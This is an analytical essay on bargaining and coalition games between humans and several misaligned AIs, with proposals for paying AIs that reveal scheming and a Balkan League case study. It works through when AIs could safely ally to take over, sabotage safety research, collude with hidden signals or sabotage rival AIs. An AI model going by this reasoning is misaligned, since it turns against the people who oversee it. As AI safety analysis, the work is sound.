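Suppose that two AIs, A and B, can defeat humanity only by working together, and that humans stay in control if either AI sides with them. Any two of the three parties can then defeat the third. Suppose also that the winners divide 100 units, and that A and B begin by agreeing to take 50 each.

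| Deal | A | B | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B split equally | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Humans win A over | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B wins humans over | 0 | 45 | 55 |
| A wins B back | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Both parties to each new deal get more than they had under the previous one, but the third offer returns everyone to the starting point. An equal three-way split is also unstable, because any two parties can leave and take 50 units each.

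No other division is stable either. A pair will leave unless its two members together receive at least 100 units. Adding this requirement across the three pairs gives 300 units but counts each party twice, so the three parties would need at least 150 units in total, and there are only 100. Game theorists call the set of divisions that no group could improve on by leaving the *core*, and here it is empty.

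*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, an early proposal, considers a bidding war of this kind, in which humans and B each bid for A's help. If A can raise humans' chance of winning by only 1 percentage point, humans won't offer it more than 1 percent of the future. Even if A could decide the outcome, it couldn't demand everything, because humans and B could make a deal without it. The proposal leaves open what would determine A's final share, and in the three-party game, the sizes of the prize and the coalitions don't determine it.

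In practice, the bidding ends when two parties make a deal that neither can leave. The result depends on who can reach whom first and whose promises the others believe. Humans may have better legal institutions, but AIs can exchange offers much faster.

A peaceful three-way deal becomes possible if fighting is destructive enough. If defeating the third party destroys a third of the prize, any two parties can win only about 67 units between them. An equal three-way split gives them that much together, so no pair gains by breaking the deal.

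### What humans would have to offer

Suppose a misaligned AI expects to get half the prize if its alliance defeats humanity, and the alliance has a 60 percent chance of succeeding. The AI gets nothing if the attack fails, and it values each part of the prize equally. Joining is then worth 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent of the prize. If the AI sees only a 50 percent chance that humans would keep a promise, they have to offer it 60 percent of the prize to match the alliance.

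Now suppose the AIs have only a 60 percent chance of agreeing on a division, and can't attack unless they agree. Joining is then worth 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percent of the prize, to A, so the share humans must offer for A's help falls to 36 percent.

The lower price isn't automatically a better bargain for humans, because the dispute has also made them safer. Without a deal, they face a 60 percent risk of losing everything in the first case and a 36 percent risk in the second. If they value each part of the universe equally and intend to keep their promise, these are also the most they would pay. In general, A's price is

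the risk of a takeover × A's expected share ÷ A's trust in humans.

Humans would offer A up to their full expected loss from a takeover, so they gain from a deal only if A's trust in them is greater than the share it expects from the other AI. The chance that the AIs will agree on a division doesn't affect this condition.

But most people would rather keep part of the universe for certain than gamble on all or nothing. If human satisfaction grew with the square root of humanity's share, humans would give up as much as 84 percent of the universe in the first case and 59 percent in the second. The dispute also lets humans make a smaller promise, which A may find easier to believe.

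How the AIs divide the gains matters more to a human bidder than how likely they are to agree. The table shows what percentage of the universe humans would have to offer each AI for its help, if the AIs are sure to agree and each thinks humans are 50 percent likely to keep their promises.

| Division between A and B | Price of A | Price of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 60 and 40 | 72 | 48 |
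| 70 and 30 | 84 | 36 |
| 90 and 10 | 108 | 12 |

If B raises A's share to 70 percent to keep A from defecting, B is left with 30 percent, and humans can win B over with a smaller offer than an equal division would require. An equal division is the hardest for humans to break, so a stronger AI that insists on a larger share weakens the alliance.

Larger alliances are easier to break if they need every member. Twenty equal AIs would each expect 5 percent of the universe, so humans would have to offer one of them only 6 percent. Humans couldn't offer 6 percent to all twenty, because that would add up to 120 percent, but one informer could be enough to break the alliance.

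Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. If the AIs share the same goals, they don't have to divide anything. He imagines that humans sincerely offer such AIs half of all future resources. There might be a 50 percent chance that humans follow through, and the AIs might halve the offer's value again because they can't be sure what they see is real. The offer might then prevent only a takeover attempt that had a 10 percent chance of success, and Finnveden is hesitant to give up so much for that. He is more optimistic about making offers to AIs whose goals differ from each other's, because those AIs also have trouble making credible promises to each other.

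The calculation changes for an AI that is easy to satisfy. Suppose A wants only 1 percent of the universe. It cares only about its chance of getting that 1 percent. If the AIs are sure to agree, joining the attack gives A a 60 percent chance, while a human promise gives it 50 percent, so it refuses even if humans offer it everything. If the AIs have only a 60 percent chance of agreeing, the attack gives A a 36 percent chance, so it accepts a human offer of 1 percent.

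However, an AI that wants so little has little reason to dispute the division, since it could let B have the other 99 percent. The lower figure would more plausibly come from A's doubt that B would hand over even 1 percent after the victory. A dispute over the division is most likely between AIs that want as much as possible, and humans would have to offer those AIs the most to win their support.

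### Proposals for paying misaligned AIs

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) describes a deal with an AI that hides its misaligned goals but is too weak to take over. In its opening story, such an AI sabotages safety research in 2028 without being caught. Later that year, the company deploys a more capable misaligned AI that eventually takes over. A deal with the earlier AI might have prevented this.

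AIs can't currently sign contracts because they aren't legal persons, so Redwood Research suggests paying them through a foundation. The company would donate money earmarked for a particular AI, and trustees would spend it on whatever harmless things that AI wanted. In return, the AI would demonstrate its misalignment, stop its sabotage, and reveal any signals it used to collude with other AIs. Most of the money would stay in escrow until humans had better tools for checking whether the AI had done so.

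Such an AI has few good alternatives. It will soon be obsolete, and it can't negotiate with a successor that doesn't exist yet. Redwood Research compares it to someone who betrays a besieged city hoping the conquerors will reward them, which has historically had mixed results for the traitors. A and B are in a better position because they exist at the same time and can bargain directly. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* also predicts that a human-level AI would trust humans more than unknown future AIs, but says an alliance is more likely between existing AIs that could win together.

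The same proposal includes a calculation of when an AI should help humans if it can only slightly change the outcome. Suppose humans win 80 percent of the time if A helps them and 70 percent if it doesn't. Humans will pay A something it values at 10. An AI victory is worth 20 to A without payment, and the other AIs promise it another 30 for its help. Helping humans is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20, or 12. Helping the AIs is worth 0.3 × 50, or 15. If A thinks the AIs have only a 60 percent chance of agreeing to pay it, this falls to 11.4, so A sides with humans, who offer less but are more likely to win and be able to pay.

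A misaligned AI also has reasons to distrust humans. They control almost everything it sees, and they can erase its memory of a negotiation while keeping the information it revealed. Redwood Research suggests training the AI on documents about the deal so that it remembers the terms later, but humans could use the same method to make it believe in a deal that never existed. Proposed remedies include paying small sums immediately, building a record of kept promises, and reserving a channel in which companies never lie to AIs.

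The informer also needs someone to believe it. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* warns that an AI may be unable to prove its misalignment to skeptics, which would greatly reduce the value of its confession. Finnveden roughly estimates a one-in-three chance that such a confession would be substantially compelling. He also estimates that a very ambitious program, in which a company promises AIs 10 percent of its equity, would reduce the overall takeover risk by about 0.1 percentage points.

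He also shows why it helps to make offers to several AIs with different goals. If three AIs each have an independent 20 percent chance of cooperating, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one will. If better offers raise each AI's chance to 35 percent, that figure rises to 73 percent. The gain would be smaller if the AIs reasoned alike, since they would tend to accept or refuse together.

### AIs that want as much as possible

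Redwood Research accepts that a powerful AI that wants as many resources as possible "will just ignore the offer" and try to take over. Humans might have to offer it a substantial part of the future, and even more to make up for its doubts that they would keep their promise. Even if they could give up that much, doing so might give the AI enough power to seize the rest.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) therefore proposes training AIs to care much less about each additional dollar as they get richer. An AI that valued all resources equally and had a 50 percent chance of taking over would demand more than half the universe. Forethought compares it with an AI that values wealth of *w* dollars at

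1 − e^(−0.01*w*).

The formula gives $100 a value of 0.63, $400 a value of 0.98, and the whole universe a value of almost exactly 1. If this AI has a 50 percent chance of taking over and a 51 percent chance of receiving a human payment, an offer of about $394, or about 10 cents a day spread over time, is enough for it to prefer the deal.

A rival that offers such an AI the whole universe can't outbid humans if the AI thinks the rival has only a 50 percent chance of keeping its promise. Forethought expects AIs to trust humans more than other AIs, because humans can make public commitments and keep them over many small deals. An apparent offer from another AI might also be a test.

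This advantage disappears if an AI trusts its allies more than it trusts humans. In the earlier case of a 60 percent chance of victory and 50 percent trust in humans, the AI in Forethought's example would refuse any human offer. If a dispute over dividing the gains reduced its chance of victory to 36 percent, it would accept an offer of slightly more than $127.

An AI that learns to be cautious with small sums may not stay cautious when it could gain control of the universe. Forethought reports early experiments in which caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to enormous hypothetical stakes. Nobody can safely test whether that caution would hold if an AI had a real chance to take over. Developers who had failed to control their AIs' goals would also have to succeed in making those AIs cautious.

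### Bargaining power that shrinks

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein examines whether humans could avoid war with AIs that have roughly human-level power. As in wars between states, some peaceful division would leave both sides better off than a destructive fight.

Goldstein thinks humans and AIs would be unusually likely to miss such a deal. Nobody has fought a war like this, and AIs' test scores don't translate into odds of victory. Many people may also see no need to bargain because they assume AIs will always be docile. If a war starts, it may be hard to keep limited. Human armies often respect obvious boundaries, such as stopping at a coastline or not using nuclear weapons, but AIs may have no territory, cities or civilians for a similar understanding to protect.

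He also expects trouble because AIs will keep getting stronger. Suppose humans have a 70 percent chance of winning a war today, but will have only a 20 percent chance in a few years. If war destroys 20 percent of the resources, humans can expect to get 56 percent of the original total by fighting now and 16 percent by fighting later. The AIs could promise them 60 percent today, but would have little reason to keep the promise once humans were weaker. Humans might therefore attack first, or the AIs might expect this and attack before them.

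The problem is worse if the deal makes one side stronger. Goldstein's example is an AI that wants permission to improve itself, since even limited permission shifts power toward it. Similarly, if humans hired A to defeat B, they would remove the only party that could help them restrain A. One commenter in the 2025 discussion suggested that an AI might help humans defeat its rivals in return for 80 percent of the future. Ruthenis replied that humans couldn't enforce such a deal or check that it was genuine. If they asked a superintelligent AI for tools to do so, it could sabotage the tools without their noticing.

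Buying information from an AI may be safer than buying its help in a war. If A reveals where B has hidden copies of itself, humans can check the claim and shut the copies down without giving A any weapons.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives a simple model of how humans lose their leverage. An AI wants zinc that humans own, and can either buy it or steal it. If humans would lose 10 from the theft and 4 from punishing the AI, they would punish it, so it buys the zinc. If the AI becomes so strong that humans would lose 15 from punishing it, they would no longer do so, and it steals the zinc.

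*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* argues that an AI that doesn't care about humans will give up at most what it would lose without their cooperation, plus the damage they could do in a conflict. If it could produce 70 percent of its output without humans, and they could destroy another 10 percent, they could get at most 40 percent of the output. If it could produce everything without them, and they could destroy only 2 percent, they could get at most 2 percent. Competition between AIs for human help raises the human share only up to the value of what humans add. If several groups of humans can supply the same thing, competition between them also lowers what each group can get.

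The model assumes, plausibly, that human leverage declines as AIs become more capable. Leverage over an AI with modest wants would eventually decline too. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* recommends giving such AIs what they want, but warns that there would still be a high risk of them taking control once they were vastly more powerful than humanity.

Humans might keep some bargaining power for longer if A and B were evenly matched. Like a small party in a divided parliament, humans could decide which side wins even if they were much weaker than either. But they keep this power only while they and one AI can together defeat the other. Once humans and A can no longer stop B, A gains nothing by accepting the humans' offer, however large.

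## A model of coalitions whose members may turn on each other

In the bidding between humans and two AIs, the parties that made a deal kept it. If nobody can make binding promises, the winners of one fight can start another among themselves, as the Balkan allies did in 1913. An AI choosing its allies then has to consider both whether they can win together and which of them could get rid of it later.

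Allies in a dictatorship may also turn on each other. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026), Egorov and Sonin cite an estimate that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), which they wrote with Daron Acemoglu, models the problem. Each party has a fixed amount of power, and any group with more than half the total can eliminate everyone else. The survivors can then do the same to one another, and nobody can credibly promise not to. Once the eliminations stop, those who remain divide the prize in proportion to their power. Because this rule settles the shares in advance, the model separates the fear of betrayal from disputes over dividing the gains.

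A coalition is *self-enforcing* if, once its members are the only ones left, none of them can safely eliminate any others. To find out which coalitions qualify, start with the smallest and work up:

- One party alone is self-enforcing, because nobody is left to threaten it.
- Two parties are not, unless they are exactly equal. The stronger has more than half their combined power and eliminates the weaker.
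- Three parties are self-enforcing if none of them is stronger than the other two combined. Eliminating one would take two, and the weaker of those two would be next, so it refuses to help.

A larger group lasts unless some smaller part of it has more than half the group's power and is itself self-enforcing, in which case that part eliminates the rest. In *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), an early version of the paper, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin wrote that this reasoning suggests three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones.

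### Two AIs or three

The economists were writing about politicians and did not apply their model to AIs. Suppose humanity has 10 units of power, and two misaligned AIs, A and B, have 4 and 7. The total is 21, so no party has more than half alone, but any two together do.

| Alliance | Combined power | First eliminated | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 11 | Humans | B eliminates A |
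| A and humans | 14 | B | Humans eliminate A |
| B and humans | 17 | A | Humans eliminate B |

The weaker member of each pair can see what would happen next, so it refuses to join. All three parties survive, even though the AIs could defeat humanity together. A would refuse even if B promised it 90 percent of the universe, because B could take it all back.

Now suppose there are three AIs, A, B and C, with 3, 4 and 5 units of power, while humanity still has 10. Together the AIs hold 12 of the 22 units, so they can win. Afterward, A and B could eliminate C, but B would then eliminate A. If C joined with either A or B to eliminate the other, C would then eliminate its partner. The weaker member of each pair would therefore refuse to join, so the alliance holds, and A, B and C get 25, 33 and 42 percent of the prize.

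Humans can't break this alliance by recruiting one or two of the AIs. Even B and C together have only 9, so humans could eliminate both of them once A was gone.

The AIs' combined share of power is almost the same in both cases, at 52 and 55 percent, but the cases differ in whether one AI can overpower its allies after the victory. In this model, whether the AIs attack depends on the balance of power among them, not on whether they agree on shares. They don't have to be equally strong. If C's power were anywhere between 3 and 7, the AIs could still defeat humanity and then be safe from one another.

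Exact ties in power change the answer. Egorov and Sonin describe a club of politicians with one vote each. A club of two is stable because neither member can outvote the other, but a club of three is unstable because any two members can expel the third and then safely share what is left. Two AIs with exactly 7 points of power each could therefore trust each other, but not if one had 7.01. Real alliances are unlikely to depend on a hundredth of a point of power, which is a reason not to take the model too literally.

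### Removing the strongest party

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin illustrate the model with the struggle to succeed Stalin. They give Stalin a power of 20, his security chief Beria 10, and Bulganin, Malenkov and Khrushchev 5, 4 and 3 in some order. The four subordinates hold 22 of the total 42, enough to eliminate Stalin, but the three weakest would then eliminate Beria, so Beria won't join them. Once Stalin dies, those three turn on Beria, as they did in 1953.

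The model implies that the three survivors should then have left one another alone. But power among them shifted, and by 1958 Khrushchev had pushed both of the others out of their top posts.

Humans could find themselves in Beria's position. Suppose humanity has power 10 and four AIs have power 3, 4, 5 and 20. The strongest AI can't win alone, and it could overpower its partners in any group smaller than all five, so nobody attacks. If humans switch it off because it looks the most dangerous, the other three AIs can safely eliminate them.

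### If the stronger side might lose

The weaker AI's refusal depends on the assumption that the side with more power always wins. Suppose instead that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total power. The AIs, with power 4 and 7, then beat humanity 52 percent of the time, and A, the weaker one, beats B in 36 percent of the fights that follow. A therefore has a 19 percent chance of ending up with everything, so it joins B against humanity if it values human control as much as, say, getting 5 percent of the universe.

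B also has less reason to betray A. With these odds, a fight would give B a 7-in-11 chance of the whole prize, which is worth no more to it than the 7/11 it already has, and the fight would destroy part of the prize. If the odds depended on the cube of each side's power, B would win 84 percent of the time. B would then gain from betrayal unless the fight destroyed about a quarter of the prize or more. But A would have a 9 percent chance of winning both fights, so it would still join.

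So the dispute protects humans in the two-AI case only if betrayal is almost certain to succeed or the weaker AI has a fairly good life under human control.

The weaker AI also has to look far enough ahead. Jandoc (2016), in *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*, tested a simple version of the model on students, who had powers of 20, 35 and 45. If they reasoned backward, all three should have stayed together, but they did so in only about 30 percent of the early games and 40 percent of the later ones. The player with a power of 20 often accepted a partner who then eliminated it. Players became warier with practice, but AIs plotting a takeover may not get any.

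### If promises can bind

A joint successor reverses the result for the AIs at 4 and 7. If the successor can enforce shares of 4/11 and 7/11, B can no longer eliminate A, so A expects 36 percent of the universe instead of nothing and joins the attack. But A has to be sure that the successor will be in place before B is free to turn on A.

Binding promises also bring back the dispute over how to divide the gains. When B could take everything later, A had no reason to care whether B promised it 36 percent or 50, but once the promise is binding, the difference is worth disputing. Fear of betrayal and disputes over shares are therefore partly alternative obstacles, and removing one can create the other.

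Humans would benefit from binding promises too. If they could commit to leaving A alone, A could safely join them against B.

### If power changes

Rapid growth can break up the alliance of AIs with strengths 3, 4 and 5. If C grows by 5 percent a week while A and B don't grow, it will be stronger than the two combined in seven weeks. If A foresees this before the attack, it has no reason to take part, and B and C can't win without A.

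If AIs double in power at regular intervals, a leader is more powerful than two equally matched rivals combined only when it is more than one doubling ahead of them. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, the two American companies behind the leader trail it by one month at the start of 2027. With a one-month lead, the leader's AI could overpower both of theirs together only if AI power doubled in less than a month.

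Growth also ends the standoff between humanity and the AIs at 4 and 7. If only B grows, again by 5 percent a week, it will pass 14 in 15 weeks and can then eliminate everyone else by itself. A would lose nothing by helping humans stop B before then, even if A expected humans to eliminate it afterward.

Winning can change the balance of power, because whoever takes over humanity's factories and data centers becomes stronger. Jandoc found that when power grows with winnings, coalitions that would otherwise be self-enforcing may not be. Suppose the AIs absorb humanity's 10 points of power. A, B and C, which start with 3, 4 and 5 points, stay safe as long as none of them ends up with more than 11 of the 22 points, so A can take up to 8 of the 10, B up to 7 and C up to 6. That leaves them many safe ways to divide the gains, whereas the AIs with 4 and 7 points are safe from each other only if the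 weaker one takes exactly 6.5.

Jandoc also showed that the rule for dividing the prize can affect which coalition the parties want. Suppose humanity has a power of 19 and faces twenty AIs with about 2 each. For parties of nearly equal power, the self-enforcing coalition sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, so fifteen AIs could safely eliminate humans and the other five AIs. But humans and ten AIs would also form a self-enforcing coalition strong enough to win. The table shows what each AI in the winning coalition would get.

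| Winning coalition | Shares in proportion to power | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen AIs | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Ten AIs and humanity | 5.1% | 9.1% |

If shares are proportional to power, the AIs prefer to leave humans out, because humans would take almost half. If every member gets the same share, the AIs do better by including humans. Unlike in the smaller examples, whether humanity survives depends on how the winners divide the prize. The AIs would also have to decide which of them to leave out.

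### Would the AIs fight each other first?

The blogger titotal argues in the essay *AGI Battle Royale* that rival AIs would start fighting long before any of them could defeat humanity. If one AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another with pencils, each threatens everything the other wants. Two versions of the same program could be enemies if an update changed its goal from blue paperclips to red ones. Since companies keep releasing new AIs, an AI that waits to grow stronger will also face more rivals.

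To estimate an AI's overall chance of success, titotal divides its chance of defeating humanity by the number of equally strong AIs competing to take over, including itself. Suppose that the chance of defeating humanity is 1 percent today and doubles every year, while the number of AIs starts at one and grows by half every year. In just under seven years, an attack would be almost certain to defeat humanity, but the AI would be one of about 15. Its overall chance would be nearly 7 percent, so it does better to wait. If the two growth rates are swapped, its overall chance falls by a quarter every year, so it does best to attack immediately, with a 1 percent chance of success. titotal thinks weak AIs might make many such doomed attacks, which would at least warn humans.

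The coalition model supports the point about newcomers. Suppose humanity has a power of 10, three AIs have 3, 4 and 5, and a new AI arrives with 6. The AIs with 4, 5 and 6 now hold 15 of the 28 units of power and can safely eliminate both humanity and the AI with 3. The weakest AI therefore has a reason to attack before the newcomer arrives, or to sabotage the newcomer's development.

titotal also considers an alliance in which AIs pool their knowledge and kill any AI that won't join, but doubts that it would last. In the essay's example, two AIs that both wait until they have defeated humanity each have a 50 percent chance of winning the universe. If one strikes the other first, it gets 51 percent and its victim 10, and if both strike, each gets 20. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which striking counts as defecting. A third party could punish the aggressor, but titotal points out that only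 another AI would be strong enough, and it would want to destroy them both.

In the coalition model, a hostile third AI can keep the other two from fighting. The AIs with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 would each eliminate the other two if they could, but none can do it alone, and any AI that helped another would risk being eliminated next. Fighting early would also ruin their chance against humanity, because any two of them have a combined strength of at most 9, and humanity has 10. Incompatible goals are therefore not enough to make AIs fight early. Even the AIs with strengths of 4 and 7, which have good reason to distrust each other, end up in a standoff.

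However, the model leaves out the advantage of surprise, which is central to titotal's argument. If striking first multiplied an AI's power by more than 1.4, the AI at 5 could defeat the other two, and their alliance would no longer be safe. But by titotal's own numbers, betrayal is a poor gamble, because it gains one percentage point if it works and loses 30 if the victim strikes back in time. If the other AI is waiting, a chance of just over 3 percent that it would notice the attack and respond makes waiting better. The argument for early fighting holds only if surprise is nearly perfect or the reward is much larger, such as control of the rival's computers.

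titotal adds that an AI that needs living humans, even as captives, would betray allies who planned to kill everyone. The coalition model can't represent this, because all its parties want the same prize.

The most hopeful case for humans in titotal's essay is one in which defeating humanity would also let an AI overpower its rivals. Whenever one AI came close, the others would help humans stop it. In the coalition model, A has a reason to help humans when B is about to outgrow everyone else, but not much earlier, since humans could eliminate A next. Humans might have little time to use its help. And if the AIs are evenly matched, there may be no leader to stop. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* assumes many AIs of roughly similar ability, the conditions in which three or more of them could most safely attack together.

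## The Balkan League: allies who won before they agreed on the spoils

In the coalition model, a weak party won't join an ally that could overpower it once they have won. But in October 1912, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro went to war against the Ottoman Empire alongside Bulgaria, which had more soldiers than the other three combined. The four had no common agreement on who would get what. They won within eight months, and a month after the peace treaty they were fighting each other over the spoils.

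The Ottomans still held a strip of Europe from the Adriatic to Constantinople. Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece all claimed Macedonia, at the center of that strip. As Hall (2014) explains in *Balkan Wars 1912-1913*, these rival claims had earlier kept the Balkan states from cooperating against the Ottomans. Talks between Serbia and Bulgaria failed over Macedonia in 1910, as did a Greek approach to Bulgaria. The dispute therefore delayed the alliance, probably by years.

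Two events then made waiting less attractive. The Young Turks, who took power in 1908, threatened to revive the empire, and in September 1911 Italy attacked it. Russia, which wanted a Balkan bloc against Austria-Hungary, encouraged the negotiators. Misaligned AIs would be under similar pressure not to wait if they expected humans to get better at controlling them.

### Two ways of leaving the division open

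Serbia and Bulgaria signed their *Treaty of Friendship and Alliance* on March 13, 1912. In a secret appendix, they agreed to jointly hold any territory they conquered and divide it within three months of peace. Bulgaria would get the land east of the Struma River and the Rhodope Mountains, and Serbia the land north and west of the Šar Mountains. Most of Macedonia lay in between, and the two allies might make it a self-governing province. If they decided that was impossible, Serbia would claim nothing beyond a line running southwest from the Bulgarian border to Lake Ohrid.

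Bulgaria would give up its claim to the land on Serbia's side of that line only if the Russian emperor approved the line. He could instead draw a different frontier within the disputed zone. Russia would also settle any other dispute about the treaty. This resembles the remedy Clifton describes, in which bargainers agree in advance on what happens if their demands clash.

Greece and Bulgaria signed a treaty on May 29 that had no terms on territory. Greek claims conflicted with Bulgaria's hopes for the port of Salonica, and time was short, according to *The Formation of the Balkan Alliance of 1912*, Project Rastko's reprint of a 1918 US government handbook. The Bulgarians thought little of the Greek army and hoped to reach Salonica first. But they needed the Greek navy to keep Ottoman troops from crossing the Aegean.

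Even the more careful treaty may not have reflected what its signatories intended. Dymarski (2014) concludes that Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece each meant to take as much of Macedonia as possible, whatever they had signed. About three weeks before the war, Serbia secretly told its diplomats to claim three towns on Bulgaria's side of the line.

| Ally | Troops | Agreement with Bulgaria on territory | Main conquests |
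|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 450,000 | | Thrace, eastern Macedonia |
| Serbia | 230,000 | A line, with a zone left to arbitration | Kosovo, central Macedonia |
| Greece | 125,000 | None | Southern Macedonia, Salonica, Aegean islands |
| Montenegro | 44,500 | None | Part of the district of Novi Pazar |

The Ottomans had about 437,000 men at the start of the war. Montenegro attacked on October 8, 1912, and by mid-November the Ottomans had lost most of their European territory. The Serbs beat their western army at Kumanovo, the Greeks entered Salonica, and the Bulgarians drove their main army back to the Chataldzha lines, fortifications about 25 miles from Constantinople. Peace talks then broke down over the fortress city of Adrianople, now Edirne, which the Bulgarians captured on March 26, 1913.

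Under the *Treaty of London* (1913), signed on May 30, the Ottomans gave up Crete and nearly everything they held on the European mainland. They kept only the land east of a line from Enos on the Aegean to Midia on the Black Sea. The treaty left the borders of Albania to the great powers and gave the rest jointly to "their Majesties the Allied Sovereigns", without dividing it among them.

### How the dispute affected the first war

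Because the division of land was unsettled, each ally had a reason to seize territory before the others could. Greece won the race to Salonica on November 8, and the Bulgarians resented it. Jacob Gould Schurman, the American envoy in Athens during both wars, writes in *The Balkan Wars* that Greek troops then occupied towns in eastern Macedonia that Bulgarian soldiers had left to fight the Ottomans. He adds that they drove out small Bulgarian detachments that had stayed behind to mark a claim. On March 5, 1913, three weeks before Edirne fell, the two armies fought at Nigrita.

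Because Bulgaria was doing so much of the fighting against the Ottomans, its allies were able to take land it wanted. This gave Bulgaria a reason to hold troops back, but it mostly didn't. The original plan was for at least 100,000 Bulgarians to fight beside the Serbs in Macedonia. Shortly before the war, the two general staffs agreed to send almost the whole Bulgarian army to Thrace instead, where the main Ottoman force was. This helped the alliance win, but it left Macedonia to the Serbs, who later said Bulgaria had broken the treaty by not fighting there.

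Serbia also kept helping Bulgaria after asking it to revise the treaty in February. About 60,000 Serbian soldiers helped take Edirne in March, and Serbia then used their help to argue for a larger share. When an opposition deputy later asked in parliament what Serbia had gained from this, a government supporter called out that it was buying back Macedonia. An ally that expects to bargain later may therefore give more help than it has to, as long as the others will accept that they owe something in return.

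The dispute did more to disrupt the end of the war. The Hellenic Army's *Treaty of Bucharest* (2022) dates the first written pact between Greece and Serbia to May 5, more than three weeks before they made peace with the Ottomans. In the *Secret Protocol Between Greece And Serbia*, they promised to support each other's borders and to help each other if Bulgaria used force. Greece and Serbia also dragged out the peace talks to gain time for military preparations, while Bulgaria hurried to finish so that it could move its army west. These maneuvers did little to help the Ottomans, who had already lost nearly everything the allies wanted.

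### From allies to enemies in a month

The agreement between Serbia and Bulgaria broke down partly because the allies won different territory from what they had expected. Austria-Hungary and Italy insisted on an independent Albania, which denied Serbia the Adriatic coast it had hoped for. Bulgaria had conquered much of Thrace, which the negotiators seem to have assumed would stay Ottoman. Serbia wanted compensation in central Macedonia, where its army already stood, but Bulgaria wanted the line it had been promised.

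The treaty also bound only two of the four winners. Schurman points out that Serbia and Bulgaria couldn't by themselves divide land that the Ottomans had ceded to all four allies. As Hall notes, Greece had never agreed to any settlement over Macedonia, and it didn't want Bulgarian territory between itself and Serbia.

The Russian emperor was supposed to settle disputes like this one. Serbia and Bulgaria accepted his arbitration on June 12, but they couldn't agree on its terms, and each doubted that he would be impartial. Bulgaria's prime minister, who seemed willing to compromise, had just resigned. His successor decided against war on June 28, according to Schurman, but that evening General Savov ordered an attack without telling him. One stated aim was to make the former allies more conciliatory, so the attack was partly a bargaining move.

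Bulgaria's attack, which began on the night of June 29, failed badly. The Serbs and Greeks pushed the Bulgarians back to their prewar borders. Bulgaria had about 500,000 men in this war and its three former allies about 479,000, so it lost to a slightly smaller force even before anyone else intervened. Romania then invaded from the north. On July 12, the Ottoman army left the Chataldzha lines, and within two weeks it had retaken Edirne almost without fighting. The Bulgarian news agency BTA's *1913 Treaty of London Brings the First Balkan War to an End* notes that the treaty never came into force.

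Under the Treaty of Bucharest, signed on August 10, Serbia and Greece got most of Macedonia. Bulgaria fared worst, but it kept some of the land it had taken from the Ottomans, including a stretch of the Aegean coast. It lost about 65,000 men in the two wars and gave up territory to Romania. It is hard to say whether the first war was worth it for Bulgaria. Serbia and Greece added to their gains from the first war by fighting the second.

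### What the Ottomans could and couldn't recover

The Ottomans lost Macedonia even though the allies hadn't agreed on how to divide it. The allies could postpone that agreement because each army could fight on its own front and keep what it captured, at least for a while. Unlike A and B in the two-plan game, they didn't have to choose a single plan that fixed everyone's share. AIs that could each take over different factories or data centers would be in much the same position, and would have the same reason to race for them.

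The Ottomans benefited from the later rift only because they had survived the first war with their capital, an army and all of Anatolia. They got back only Edirne and the surrounding part of Thrace, not Macedonia, Salonica or Crete. A war between the victorious AIs might similarly let humans regain something if humans still had an army or controlled some computing power, but not if the AIs had killed everyone.

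Denmark fared worse than the Ottomans. In 1864, Prussia and Austria defeated it and jointly took the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein. The two powers soon quarreled over what to do with the duchies and went to war in 1866, but Denmark was too weak to take advantage and regained no territory at the time.

The Ottomans also had chances to divide their enemies before the war. In 1908 they proposed an alliance to Greece, Serbia and Romania, and Greece responded favorably, according to the Hellenic Army's *Building up alliances before venturing into Balkan Wars* (2022). The Greek prime minister, Eleftherios Venizelos, later said he had offered to leave Crete under the sultan and pay an annual tribute for it if the Ottomans let Cretan deputies sit in the Greek parliament. The Young Turks refused. A more flexible Ottoman government came to power in 1912 with concessions ready, but Greece had already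 decided to join the other Balkan states.

Venizelos told this story to a parliament that was attacking him for allying with Bulgaria, so he had a reason to exaggerate his efforts for peace. If the account is accurate, the Ottomans could have kept Greece out of the war by conceding little, and they refused. Greece was the only ally with a navy, and its ships stopped Ottoman reinforcements from reaching the Balkans by sea. Humans who waited until an attack was imminent to make AIs an offer could also find that the AIs demanded more or were no longer willing to make a deal.

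### How often victorious allies fight each other

The Balkan League is famous because it collapsed so quickly, which makes it a poor guide to how often victorious coalitions collapse. The political scientist Scott Wolford examined peace among victorious allies more generally in *The Problem of Shared Victory* (2017). A follow-up, Phillips and Wolford's *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (2021), counts 26 war-winning coalitions since 1815, 12 of which had members who fought each other after their victory.

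Suppose two equally strong AIs took that record as their own odds of fighting each other later, and expected such a war to destroy 40 percent of the prize. Each would then expect to get about 41 percent of the universe instead of 50. That loss is real, but far too small to make an AI prefer human control, which it values at 5 percent. So a coalition can be well worth joining even if it has a nearly even chance of breaking up violently.

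Phillips and Wolford also study when peace between victors lasts, using a game-theoretic model and statistical tests of when former partners go to war. When one victor grows stronger relative to another, it may no longer accept their settlement, and war becomes more likely. They find this effect only when the defeated side isn't too powerful. If the loser is strong enough to try to reverse the result, the victors have a reason to stay together.

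Victors are less likely to fight each other while the loser is still strong, so a fight is most likely when the loser is too weak to profit from it. In 1913 the Ottomans were weak enough for the allies to turn on each other but strong enough to retake Edirne once Bulgaria's army was busy elsewhere. Humans who had lost to a group of AIs would need to be in a similar position to benefit from a fight among them, and the AIs would have strong reason to prevent that.

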